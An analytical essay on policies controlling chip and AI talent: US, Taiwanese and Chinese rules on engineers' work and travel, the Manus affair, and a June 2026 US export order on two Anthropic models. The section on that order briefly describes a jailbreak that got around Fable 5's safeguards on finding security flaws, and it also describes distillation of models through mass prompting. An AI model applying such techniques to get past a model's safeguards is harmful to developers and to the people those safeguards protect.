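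Gerald Yin, the founder and chairman of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), gave up his American citizenship. AMEC makes etching machines, which cut patterns into the surface of a chip. An American needs a licence to make decisions such as approving the sale of one to an advanced Chinese plant. *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (Zhang, 2025) reports that AMEC disclosed the change in its 2024 annual report. According to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026), Yin, then 82, planned to sell about 7 percent of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

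The company's filing attributes the sale to his change of nationality but does not explain why he changed it. An AI-generated digest accompanying the Caixin article links the change to the 2022 rule, which is plausible given the timing and his job. The digest also notes that AMEC still listed him as an American in its 2022 annual report, so he evidently did not have to choose within days. He may have stayed out of restricted decisions in the meantime.

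In Yin's case, the rule did not deny China an experienced chip executive. The rule only works on people who value their American status more than their work in China, and someone who has spent two decades building a company in Shanghai may not. But giving up citizenship does not remove every restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone who acquired controlled technology in the United States may still need a licence to pass it to Chinese nationals. That requirement is much harder to enforce against someone who has moved to China permanently.

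### How far it set the plants back

There is good evidence that engineers left, but very little on how their absence affected production. The equipment limits and the rule on people took effect at almost the same time as the Commerce Department put Yangtze Memory on its "unverified list", which made American technology harder for the company to buy. Bloomberg could not establish which of these restrictions had caused the withdrawals. One of its sources expected Yangtze Memory to keep some production lines running on stockpiled components.

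The rule on people probably added little to the limits on American equipment makers. Their engineers depend on American spare parts, software and technical data, which the equipment controls already restricted. The rule probably mattered more for Americans at Chinese companies and, until the 2023 exemption, for those at Dutch or Japanese suppliers.

The bureau widened the equipment controls in the same set of rules as that exemption, so the exemption's effect on output is hard to isolate. If Americans at allied suppliers had returned to Chinese plants while everything else stayed the same, an increase in output would have suggested how much their absence had reduced it.

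Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, fell 9.3 percent in three days in reaction to the package as a whole, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst halved the forecast for its growth in 2023. These figures reflect market expectations and do not distinguish the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing machines.

RSIS (2022), a Singaporean school of international studies, predicted that the restrictions might worsen China's shortage of chip specialists, which a Chinese industry paper had projected at about 250,000 by 2022. A few hundred Americans are a tiny fraction of that shortage, though their experience made them more valuable than most groups that size. Some had already left because of China's strict pandemic rules, so a count of departures would overstate the effect of the US rule.

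Chinese chipmaking kept advancing after the rule, though it might have advanced faster without the restrictions. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. AMEC's revenue grew by almost 44 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's digest, no doubt partly because Chinese plants needed domestic replacements for American machines. Comparing Chinese companies that employed many Americans in 2022 with similar companies that employed few would give better evidence of the rule's effect, but no such study seems to exist. The most defensible conclusion is that the rule caused sharp disruption for some weeks or months, while any lasting damage came mainly from the lack of equipment.

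### Taiwan's limits on engineers

Taiwan has more to lose from mainland recruitment than the United States does, because its engineers make many of the world's most advanced chips and speak the same language as the companies trying to hire them. In May 2022, its legislature tightened the law in two ways that differ from the American approach.

The first is travel approval. People who work on designated core technologies with enough government funding must get permission before going to mainland China, and this continues for three years after they leave the work. Those who travel without permission can be fined up to NT$10 million (roughly $300,000). The government's first list of core technologies, in December 2023, included chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. Because the rule also depends on government funding, an engineer at a private company may know more valuable secrets than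 a government-funded researcher and still travel freely.

Taiwan also prosecutes mainland companies that do business or recruit there without permission. These companies often work through firms that hide their ownership. In March 2025, investigators said they were looking into 11 mainland companies. They accused one, SMIC, of using a Samoan-registered company as cover to hire engineers in Taiwan. The legislature also made stealing core technology for the mainland a crime punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison.

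The American rule makes the engineer responsible, while Taiwan's recruitment law places much of the responsibility on the employer. Taiwan's approach has a practical advantage, because a hidden recruitment office has a lease, a payroll and local managers whom police can question. It is less useful once an engineer has moved to Shanghai to work openly. Investigators handled more than 100 recruitment cases between late 2020 and early 2025, which shows that they enforce the law and that mainland companies kept trying to recruit engineers.

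### Whether a similar rule could cover AI researchers

Section 744.6 of the American rules already forbids US persons without a licence to take any job that they know may assist Chinese military intelligence. This applies whether or not the job involves a plant or a machine, and even if the person works from home. An American therefore needs a licence to knowingly improve an AI model for a Chinese military intelligence agency.

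To extend the rule to commercial AI companies, the bureau would have to argue that work on their models could support weapons or military intelligence, much as it argued about chips in 2022. It would also have to specify which companies the rule covers. This might be easier than with chips, because few Chinese companies build frontier models. The bureau could name them or set a threshold based on how much computing power a company uses.

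A similar rule for AI researchers would be much harder to enforce, because they can suggest a better training method in a video call, while someone repairing a chip plant's machine usually has to go to a known location. The chip rule covers only deliveries and servicing, which would make little sense for AI, where the valuable contribution is often advice. The bureau would need to restrict employment or consulting in general, as it does for military intelligence, and then detect work that leaves few traces.

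The chip rule also excludes published information and the results of fundamental research. If an AI rule kept that exclusion, Americans could keep contributing to the openly published code and papers that Chinese companies use. Without the exclusion, Americans would need government licenses for much of ordinary scientific exchange.

The rule would be easiest to enforce inside the United States. If a Chinese company ran an AI laboratory in California, everyone working there would count as a US person, whatever their nationality, and investigators could check its payroll. But the company could move the work to Singapore or Beijing, and employees without American citizenship or permanent residence would stop being US persons when they left the country. The rule would also not cover a Chinese researcher on a work visa who quits an American AI company and goes home, although this is the departure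 that worries American officials most.

Such a rule might even make researchers less willing to settle in the United States. Unlike a temporary visa, a green card would restrict whom they could work for after leaving the country. Researchers who might want to return to China would have a reason not to apply for a green card.

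## China's travel limits on AI staff

Chinese officials also worry about losing AI researchers, and in 2026 they tightened control over who may leave the country. They reportedly began requiring selected people at private AI companies to get approval before each trip abroad. The government also published a regulation that lets it ban citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on technology exports. These measures are separate, though news reports often conflate them. The approval requirement is known only through anonymous sources, and the people it covers may not have broken any rule.

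### From advice to approval

For years the Chinese government has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, which commonly keep their senior managers' passports. Staff at private technology companies had more freedom to travel.

In late February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that officials feared travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) noted that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and that there was no official ban.

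NDTV, citing the technology news site The Information, later reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that it was unclear whether the company or the government wanted this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. Officials in Zhejiang were also screening investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's managers. This screening makes it more likely that the government was involved in the passport rule, but does not prove it.

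On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. According to ThePrint's reprint of the story, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), some engineers at private companies already had to tell the authorities about their travel plans, but did not necessarily have to wait for an answer. Officials were now choosing people by their importance to the country, rather than simply by rank or employer, and had notified a mix of founders, researchers and executives.

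Four months later, on 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list. Two of them said that agencies had already told several specialists to get their relatives' trips approved, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

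These stories are less well confirmed than their coverage in many countries suggests, because nearly all of it goes back to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the May report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*), and China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Still, the practice very probably exists, because three news organisations reported increasingly strict controls over about a year and a half, and the controls resemble those Beijing has long imposed on scientists in state jobs.

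The details of the travel limits are much less certain. No report gives the number of people on the list, names the office that decides, or describes a way to appeal. Nobody has reported how often officials refuse, which may matter most. Slow answers can also restrict travel, since an engineer can still attend conferences and visit customers if approval takes two days, but effectively cannot if it takes three months.

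Chinese engineers apparently learn from an official that they need approval to travel, and no report mentions an end date for the requirement. Taiwan's law on travel approval, by contrast, specifies which technologies it covers and when the requirement ends.

### What Order No. 841 allows

The published law is the Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), issued as Order No. 841. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and it took effect on 15 September 2026. Most of its 19 articles do not concern AI. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focused on safety warnings for tourists and did not mention technology. The provision relevant to AI researchers is one sentence in Article 4.

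The commerce ministry or another relevant department of the State Council may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave the country if that person has violated export controls, the rules on importing and exporting technology, or other regulations. The violation must also be one that "may endanger" national industrial or technological security. Immigration officers enforce the decision at the border.

Article 4's technology provision covers people who have already violated a rule. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou breaks Chinese export rules by sending a friend in Singapore a system design without the required licence. The commerce ministry can ban the engineer from leaving if it thinks the design could help foreign companies overtake a Chinese industry. The provision does not seem to apply if the engineer accepts a job in Singapore but has sent nobody anything, because its wording gives officials no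 power to stop engineers from leaving merely because of what they might tell a future employer.

Article 4's technology provision requires no earlier penalty or court judgment, so the department that wants an exit ban can apparently decide for itself whether the engineer broke the rules. By contrast, the article allows exit bans for passport fraud and illegal border crossing only after the authorities have punished the person with administrative detention.

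It can also choose how long the ban lasts. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, points out that the technology provision has no fixed time limit, whereas bans for border offences, and for unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security, run from six months to three years.

Article 6 requires the department to tell the person in writing the facts and reasons for the decision, its legal basis and how to challenge it. The department may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". A department that has found a threat to technological security could easily claim the national security exception, so an engineer might learn of the ban only at passport control.

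Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the order fairly narrowly. In their view, the government is not allowed to stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and the order creates no new system of exit approvals. They also write that notice must come before a ban, though Article 6 does not specify that sequence. Their reading of what triggers a ban fits the text well, but it is a law firm's advice to clients and does not bind any ministry.

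The same lawyers advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. If conversation counts, an engineer might break the rules by answering a detailed question at a conference. The lawyers also advise companies to be especially careful when core staff move abroad together or an employee joins a foreign competitor.

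| | Travel approval | Exit ban under the technology provision |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anonymous sources | Published law |
| People it covers | Selected AI and chip staff, and some spouses and children | Chinese citizens who have broken export-control, technology-trade or related rules |
| Test | Importance to the country | The breach may endanger industrial or technological security |
| Who decides | Unnamed authorities | The commerce ministry or another State Council department |
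| Duration | Unknown | No fixed term |
| Notice | Officials reportedly inform people | In writing, with exceptions |

If Bloomberg's reports are right, the approval requirement must rest on something other than this provision. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance, and a twelve-year-old whose mother runs a chip company has presumably not violated export controls. The legal basis may be the older Exit and Entry Administration Law, which Song and Guan note already provided for exit restrictions. The requirement may also involve no formal exit restriction. Writing about public officials, Song and Guan distinguish an employer's internal approval procedure from an exit ban that border officers enforce. An AI company can keep its engineers in China without an exit ban by holding their passports. No report explains what would happen to a listed engineer who still had a passport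 and went to the airport without approval.

Article 3 allows border officers to question travellers about their reasons for leaving, ask for documents and electronic data, and stop anyone who makes a false statement. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has a job interview in California could be stopped without having exported anything. It is not known whether officers use the article in this way.

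No use of the technology provision seems to be public yet. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how China interprets its wide powers only once there were cases. Chong cited Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June, as a sign of how many people the authorities might stop from leaving. His detention shows that officials have a lot of discretion, but it is weak evidence about Article 4, which covers only Chinese citizens and was not yet in force.

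The order may affect behaviour even if officials never use it. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. AI engineers have more reason than most people to take such warnings seriously.

### The Manus affair

Manus, a start-up known for an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, then bought it for about $2 billion. The deal provoked a backlash in China because it would give an American competitor technology and talent developed in China.

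In April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated. By late September Meta had started to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

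Restrictions on individual trips are a weak defence against a move like this. The founders of a young company can go to Singapore before any official considers them important, and hire or transfer the rest of the team from there. Manus was already based outside China when Meta made its offer. The founders' presence in China gave Beijing leverage that it did not have over a Singaporean company. The published accounts don't establish whether that leverage decided the outcome, since Beijing had other ways to put pressure on the deal.

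The Manus affair clearly increased official concern about losing technology and talent, but it probably did not start the travel controls. The warnings about travel to the United States and the reports about DeepSeek's passports came more than a year before Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Bloomberg's sources said the approval requirement was not necessarily linked to Manus, and 黃 found no evidence of a direct link.

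The reported treatment of the co-founders also shows that China could already stop people from leaving the country well before Order No. 841 took effect. The new technology provision therefore adds less power than people alarmed by it suggest. Its main effect may be to give companies and researchers a published warning.

Other founders could draw opposite lessons from Manus. Some will decide that a foreign sale is not worth the trouble and keep their companies in China, which would benefit the country. Others may leave even earlier, take their families with them and avoid going back, and China would lose from that. There are no figures yet on how common either reaction is.

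### How much DeepSeek depends on experience abroad

A country loses little by restricting travel if its researchers learn nothing important abroad. The most detailed evidence on this is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which traces the education and careers of the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank that published the study, Zegart and Johnston could identify with confidence the earlier experience of 201 researchers, 171 of whom were then at Chinese institutions.

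Zegart and Johnston found that about a quarter of the contributors had ties to the United States, and that 63 percent of this group had spent just one year there. That leaves about 9 percent of all contributors, or roughly 18 people, who had spent longer there.

The few who have worked abroad may matter disproportionately. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a later update by Johnston and Zegart, describes the 80 researchers with any American affiliation as the most accomplished group in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations each. The median for the whole pool was 681, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a few famous researchers can pull an average far above the median. Citations also partly reflect DeepSeek's own success, since the pool's median was 249 before other scientists began citing the company's 2025 work.

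Even a fair comparison would not show that time in America made these people better researchers. Foreign universities and companies choose the strongest applicants, so researchers who have worked abroad would probably have more citations than their colleagues even if they had learned nothing there. The data are consistent with either a large or a small benefit from foreign experience.

Most of the 80 now work in China. Thirteen contributors had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them returned too. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The study began with people who had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so it leaves out almost everyone who went to America and stayed. Its high return rate is therefore consistent with the high stay rates found among Chinese doctoral graduates in the United States.

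Johnston and Zegart found that how long a contributor had spent in the United States did not predict whether that person stayed. At least within this group, someone who had lived there for five or ten years might still return to China. China could therefore lose such people if its exit rules make them hesitate to return.

DeepSeek may also depend less on returnees than other Chinese AI companies do. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in the United States, and Tencent hired its chief AI scientist from OpenAI. Those companies could lose their most important hires under a rule that seemed harmless to DeepSeek.

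### What China might gain

The approval requirement could help China keep people whom American companies would otherwise recruit, because engineers would have to leave the country to take most of these jobs, and officials can refuse permission. The requirement does little to prevent job offers, since companies can interview engineers by video.

An engineer who gets permission for a single trip, such as a conference in Vancouver, could decide never to come back. The reported extension of the rule to families would make this much harder, because very few people would choose to stay abroad if officials had not let their spouse and children leave too. Bloomberg's sources say the purpose is to stop the loss of know-how and information to the United States. They do not say that officials mean to use families to guarantee that staff return, but the rule would have that effect.

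How much China gains from the travel limits depends on how many people would otherwise have left, and that number was probably already falling. A growing share of Chinese-trained researchers were working in China before Bloomberg reported any approval requirement, and American visa policy had made leaving less attractive.

The best argument for the requirement is that losing a few people can matter a great deal. Someone who has directed the training of a leading model knows which experiments failed, what the company plans to do next and which colleagues are worth hiring. Keeping ten such people might be worth the inconvenience to several hundred others. Officials reportedly choose people one by one, so they may be able to limit the rule to this group. But the list is secret, which also makes it easy to expand, and Bloomberg's sources expect Beijing to add more names.

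The benefit for secrecy is more limited. Fewer trips mean fewer chances for engineers to reveal too much in conversation, for foreign intelligence services to approach them, or for foreign governments to arrest them. The fear of arrest has some basis, since Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States in 2018.

But information can leave China without anyone travelling. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights for anyone to download. In a dispute in September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending millions of prompts to its Claude models, some of them containing users' names, email addresses and corporate information. China's internet regulator then began checking whether the two companies had exposed confidential data, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA summarises. If Anthropic's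 account is right, Chinese companies sent sensitive information to an American competitor over the internet while officials were deciding which of the companies' engineers could travel.

### What it might cost

Travel limits also reduce what Chinese researchers can learn from foreigners. Because leading American AI companies publish so little, their competitors depend more on what people say to each other. A Chinese engineer at a conference may give away some know-how and pick up some in return. China probably gains more than it loses from these exchanges in subjects where American companies are ahead, but it may lose more in subjects where Chinese companies lead, such as getting good results from limited computing power.

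In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS in Singapore, warned that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li expected students and mid-career engineers to become less mobile, while elite researchers and founders might still have the networks and resources to cross borders. But the Chinese approval requirement, as Bloomberg describes it, directly restricts the elite. Students can still leave, though American visa officers may refuse them.

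The American quotas of the 1920s offer some support for Li's concern, but their damage took years to appear, and AI researchers can now speak to foreign colleagues by video every day. Meeting less often in person probably causes gradual harm, but it would be very hard to detect in a field where so much else changes every few months.

The requirement also gives ambitious people a reason to leave early. Officials apply it to people who are already important, so a new graduate can travel freely but may lose that freedom after leading a successful project. Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Someone who leaves at 24 takes fewer company secrets than they would at 34, but China loses those ten years of their work and possibly the rest of their career.

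Bloomberg expects the restrictions to make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. This is plausible, since a strong engineer might prefer a less important job if joining DeepSeek's core team means asking an official for permission to visit family abroad. But for many people, a high salary and the chance to work on a leading model will outweigh the trouble.

Researchers already abroad face a similar choice about going home. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). China offers returnees generous grants and senior jobs, but taking a senior job may make a researcher important enough for the list. A researcher with a partner or children in California would have particular reason to hesitate.

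Chinese-born engineers who return to work in China's chip industry may face restrictions whether they hold American or Chinese citizenship. Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, and China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who has become an American falls outside it. However, that engineer needs an American licence for certain work at advanced Chinese chip plants. An engineer who gives up American citizenship to escape that rule and becomes Chinese again is subject to Article 4.

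Losing even a few returnees could cancel the gain, as a rough calculation shows. If the approval list contains 300 names and 3 percent of them would otherwise leave each year, the requirement keeps nine people a year in China. Both numbers are guesses, because the real ones are secret. Carnegie's data for NeurIPS 2025 imply that roughly 1,800 authors in the data had a first degree from China but worked elsewhere. If the requirement led nine of them not to return that year, lowering the return rate by half a percentage point, China would have no net gain in headcount.

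A simple headcount somewhat understates the policy's benefit, because the people on the list matter more than a typical returnee. If each one counted as five returnees, the yearly return rate would have to fall by 2.5 percentage points to cancel the gain. Many of the 1,800 would also have little to fear, since they would never become important enough for officials to notice. The senior researchers whom China most wants back have the most reason to stay away, and they are so few that a handful of refusals might not show up in any statistics.

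## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the deemed export rule to the use of two Anthropic AI models, and the company had to block its own foreign engineers from using either. The rule, which treats some disclosures on American soil as exports, has applied to defence contractors, chip companies and universities for decades. It lets the government cut a foreign researcher off from a technology while the person stays in the same country and job, whereas China's travel limits take effect when someone tries to leave.

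### When sharing technology counts as an export

The rule depends on what counts as a release. The standard example is giving a foreign engineer the source code of a controlled program. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau of Industry and Security set some limits in 2016. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is having access to technology without actually seeing it. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read.

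The law treats the release as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Whether the employer needs a licence depends on that country and the technology.

For some technologies, exceptions let companies share them with nationals of partner countries without a licence. Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. This is presumably because Washington trusts partner governments to keep the technology from countries such as China.

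Unless an exception applies, the employer has to apply for a licence for each person and attach a résumé, which officials use to judge whether the technology might reach people who should not have it. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access which technology. Until they decide, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work.

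Universities mostly avoid these restrictions because the rule exempts fundamental research. Researchers have defended that freedom before, persuading the Commerce Department in 2006 to drop rules that would have made campus work harder for some foreign scientists, according to Physics Today's *International Talent Still Welcome* (2006). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government may now narrow the exemption. The exemption does little for frontier AI companies because they keep their most valuable methods secret.

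### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with safeguards that limit its use for tasks such as finding security flaws in software. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and was available to fewer users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, a few days after Fable's release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that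 quickly, so it shut both models off for all customers. Its other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had reported a possible way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with officials on the day of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites a single unnamed source for another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

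Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak justified the order. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argues that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

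David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a very different account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called the release reckless and said that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Helen Toner of CSET told the Financial Times that jailbreaks cannot be fully fixed and that officials should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar abilities. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before the order. The public evidence does not show whether Amodei refused a reasonable request, or how much Anthropic's existing quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models contributed to the order. The administration denied that the two were linked, but Defense Secretary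 Pete Hegseth linked them on social media.

A nationality rule is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Toner also objected that the order took the models away from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts similarly warned that the ban could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). A restriction on foreign users would make more sense if a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. But neither reported reason for the order involved Anthropic's staff, and it seems to have covered them only because export law applies to foreign persons wherever they work.

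Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for the next four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, expressly including deemed exports, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

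It is unclear what had changed. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made significant progress and had promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, but he did not explain how it had dealt with the jailbreak. He also reserved the right to change the scope of the controls.

### "Foreign person" or "foreign national"

Anthropic's statement and most news reports described a ban on "foreign nationals", which in ordinary English includes a Chinese citizen who has held a green card for ten years. The legal term "foreign person" does not include someone in that position, so whether some of the company's longest-serving foreign staff could keep working with the models depended on which term applied.

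| Anthropic employee | If the order covers "foreign persons" | If it covers every "foreign national" |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | Free to use the models | Free to use the models |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Free to use the models | Needs a licence |
| Iranian citizen with asylum in the US | Free to use the models | Needs a licence |
| British citizen on an H-1B visa | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
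| Canadian citizen working in Canada | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The narrower reading, which excludes permanent residents, is almost certainly right. Just Security and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) both describe the 12 June requirement as covering foreign persons. Harvard Law Review, discussing the letter after Bloomberg published it, uses "foreign nationals" but ties the term to the definition in the export regulations, which leaves out permanent residents. Lutnick wrote "foreign national employees" on 26 June, but he was granting an exemption, which could not extend the order to anyone new.

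The order was poorly targeted if its purpose was to keep the models from China. A British engineer on a work visa lost access, while a Chinese citizen with a green card did not need a licence. Ordinary deemed export rules distinguish between Britain and China, but Lutnick required a licence for every country.

### Whether using a model is an export at all

The order also depended on a new idea of what counts as a release. Fable's users send requests and receive answers over the internet without seeing the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it.

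The department's best argument would probably be about distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If the answers can convey much of what a model has learned, giving someone access starts to look like handing over technology. Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code. This is a good answer about the text of the rules, but it does less to settle how dangerous distillation is.

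Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and nobody had previously used it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on them.

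The law is much clearer for the few Anthropic employees who can open the model's weights than for the rest. Those employees have the technology itself, and giving them access is probably a release under the existing rules. Most staff only send requests to the model, as customers do. A control limited to weights would have been easier to defend in court and would have affected far fewer people.

### What the order meant for research staff

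There is no public count of the employees affected. Anthropic had roughly 3,000 employees at the time, according to The New York Times. It had won H-1B approval for 219 workers since fiscal 2021, who would be about 7 percent of its staff if all were still there on that visa. Some must have left or obtained green cards since, but the figure omits people on other visas and foreign staff abroad, so the true number could easily be higher. Each affected employee would have needed a separate licence application.

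A visa officer considers one applicant at a time, and a refusal usually keeps out someone who has not yet started the job. Lutnick did not have to consider individuals because he wrote to the company, which could comply within the hour by switching off accounts and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. An engineer on an H-1B visa kept the visa, job and salary but could no longer use the models. Because the government had made no decision about that engineer in particular, the engineer apparently had nothing to appeal.

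Staff who were locked out of the two models could still use Opus 4.8, so their work did not have to stop completely. It is unclear whether American employees kept internal access to them while customers had none. If they did, teams would have had to divide their work by immigration status.

Such a division is hard to maintain in a company that uses each model to build the next. Suppose a British engineer on a work visa writes software for training Anthropic's next model. She submits a change to the code, and an automated reviewer that runs on Mythos suggests a correction. She has now received output from Mythos without opening it. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that a nationality rule can cover this kind of indirect use through internal tools and autonomous agents. To comply, Anthropic would have to find every tool that calls the model and make each one check who will see the result.

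The engineer could ask an American colleague to run the model and send her the code it writes. The June order covered the models and did not mention their output. But Just Security argues that some answers can themselves be controlled technology, such as those from tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. The colleague would then have to judge whether each answer was controlled before passing it on. If the government treated the next model the same way, the engineer would need a licence to run a system she was helping to create.

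If such a rule applied to every company, each leading company would lose part of its technical staff while it waited for licences. Citizens and permanent residents could continue working, so Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* goes too far when it concludes that the rule might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them.

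### The proposal to bar foreign staff across the industry

Anthropic's competitors had reason to think they might face similar restrictions. Before the Anthropic order, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at all American AI labs from frontier models, according to Just Security's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. The companies objected, and the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June did not include the ban. After the Anthropic letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI had argued forcefully to officials that the United States can stay ahead only by hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

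The report seems to rest on anonymous sources, and no draft of the proposal appears to be public. It is therefore impossible to tell how seriously officials considered the idea, whether they meant it to cover green-card holders, or whether they meant it to restrict all use of the models or only access to the weights.

Some restriction on staff is easier to justify than the restriction on customers was. The models employees use internally are usually more capable and less constrained than the public versions, and a few employees can access the weights. A ban on all foreign staff would remove that access for anyone who is not yet a permanent resident.

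The main objection to an access ban is that people can still take what they know elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Qian Xuesen likewise decided to leave only after he lost his clearance. A permanent ban could cause the leak it was meant to prevent. The June order did not last long enough to test Marcus's prediction, and no wave of departures seems to have followed it.

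### Orders and requests since June

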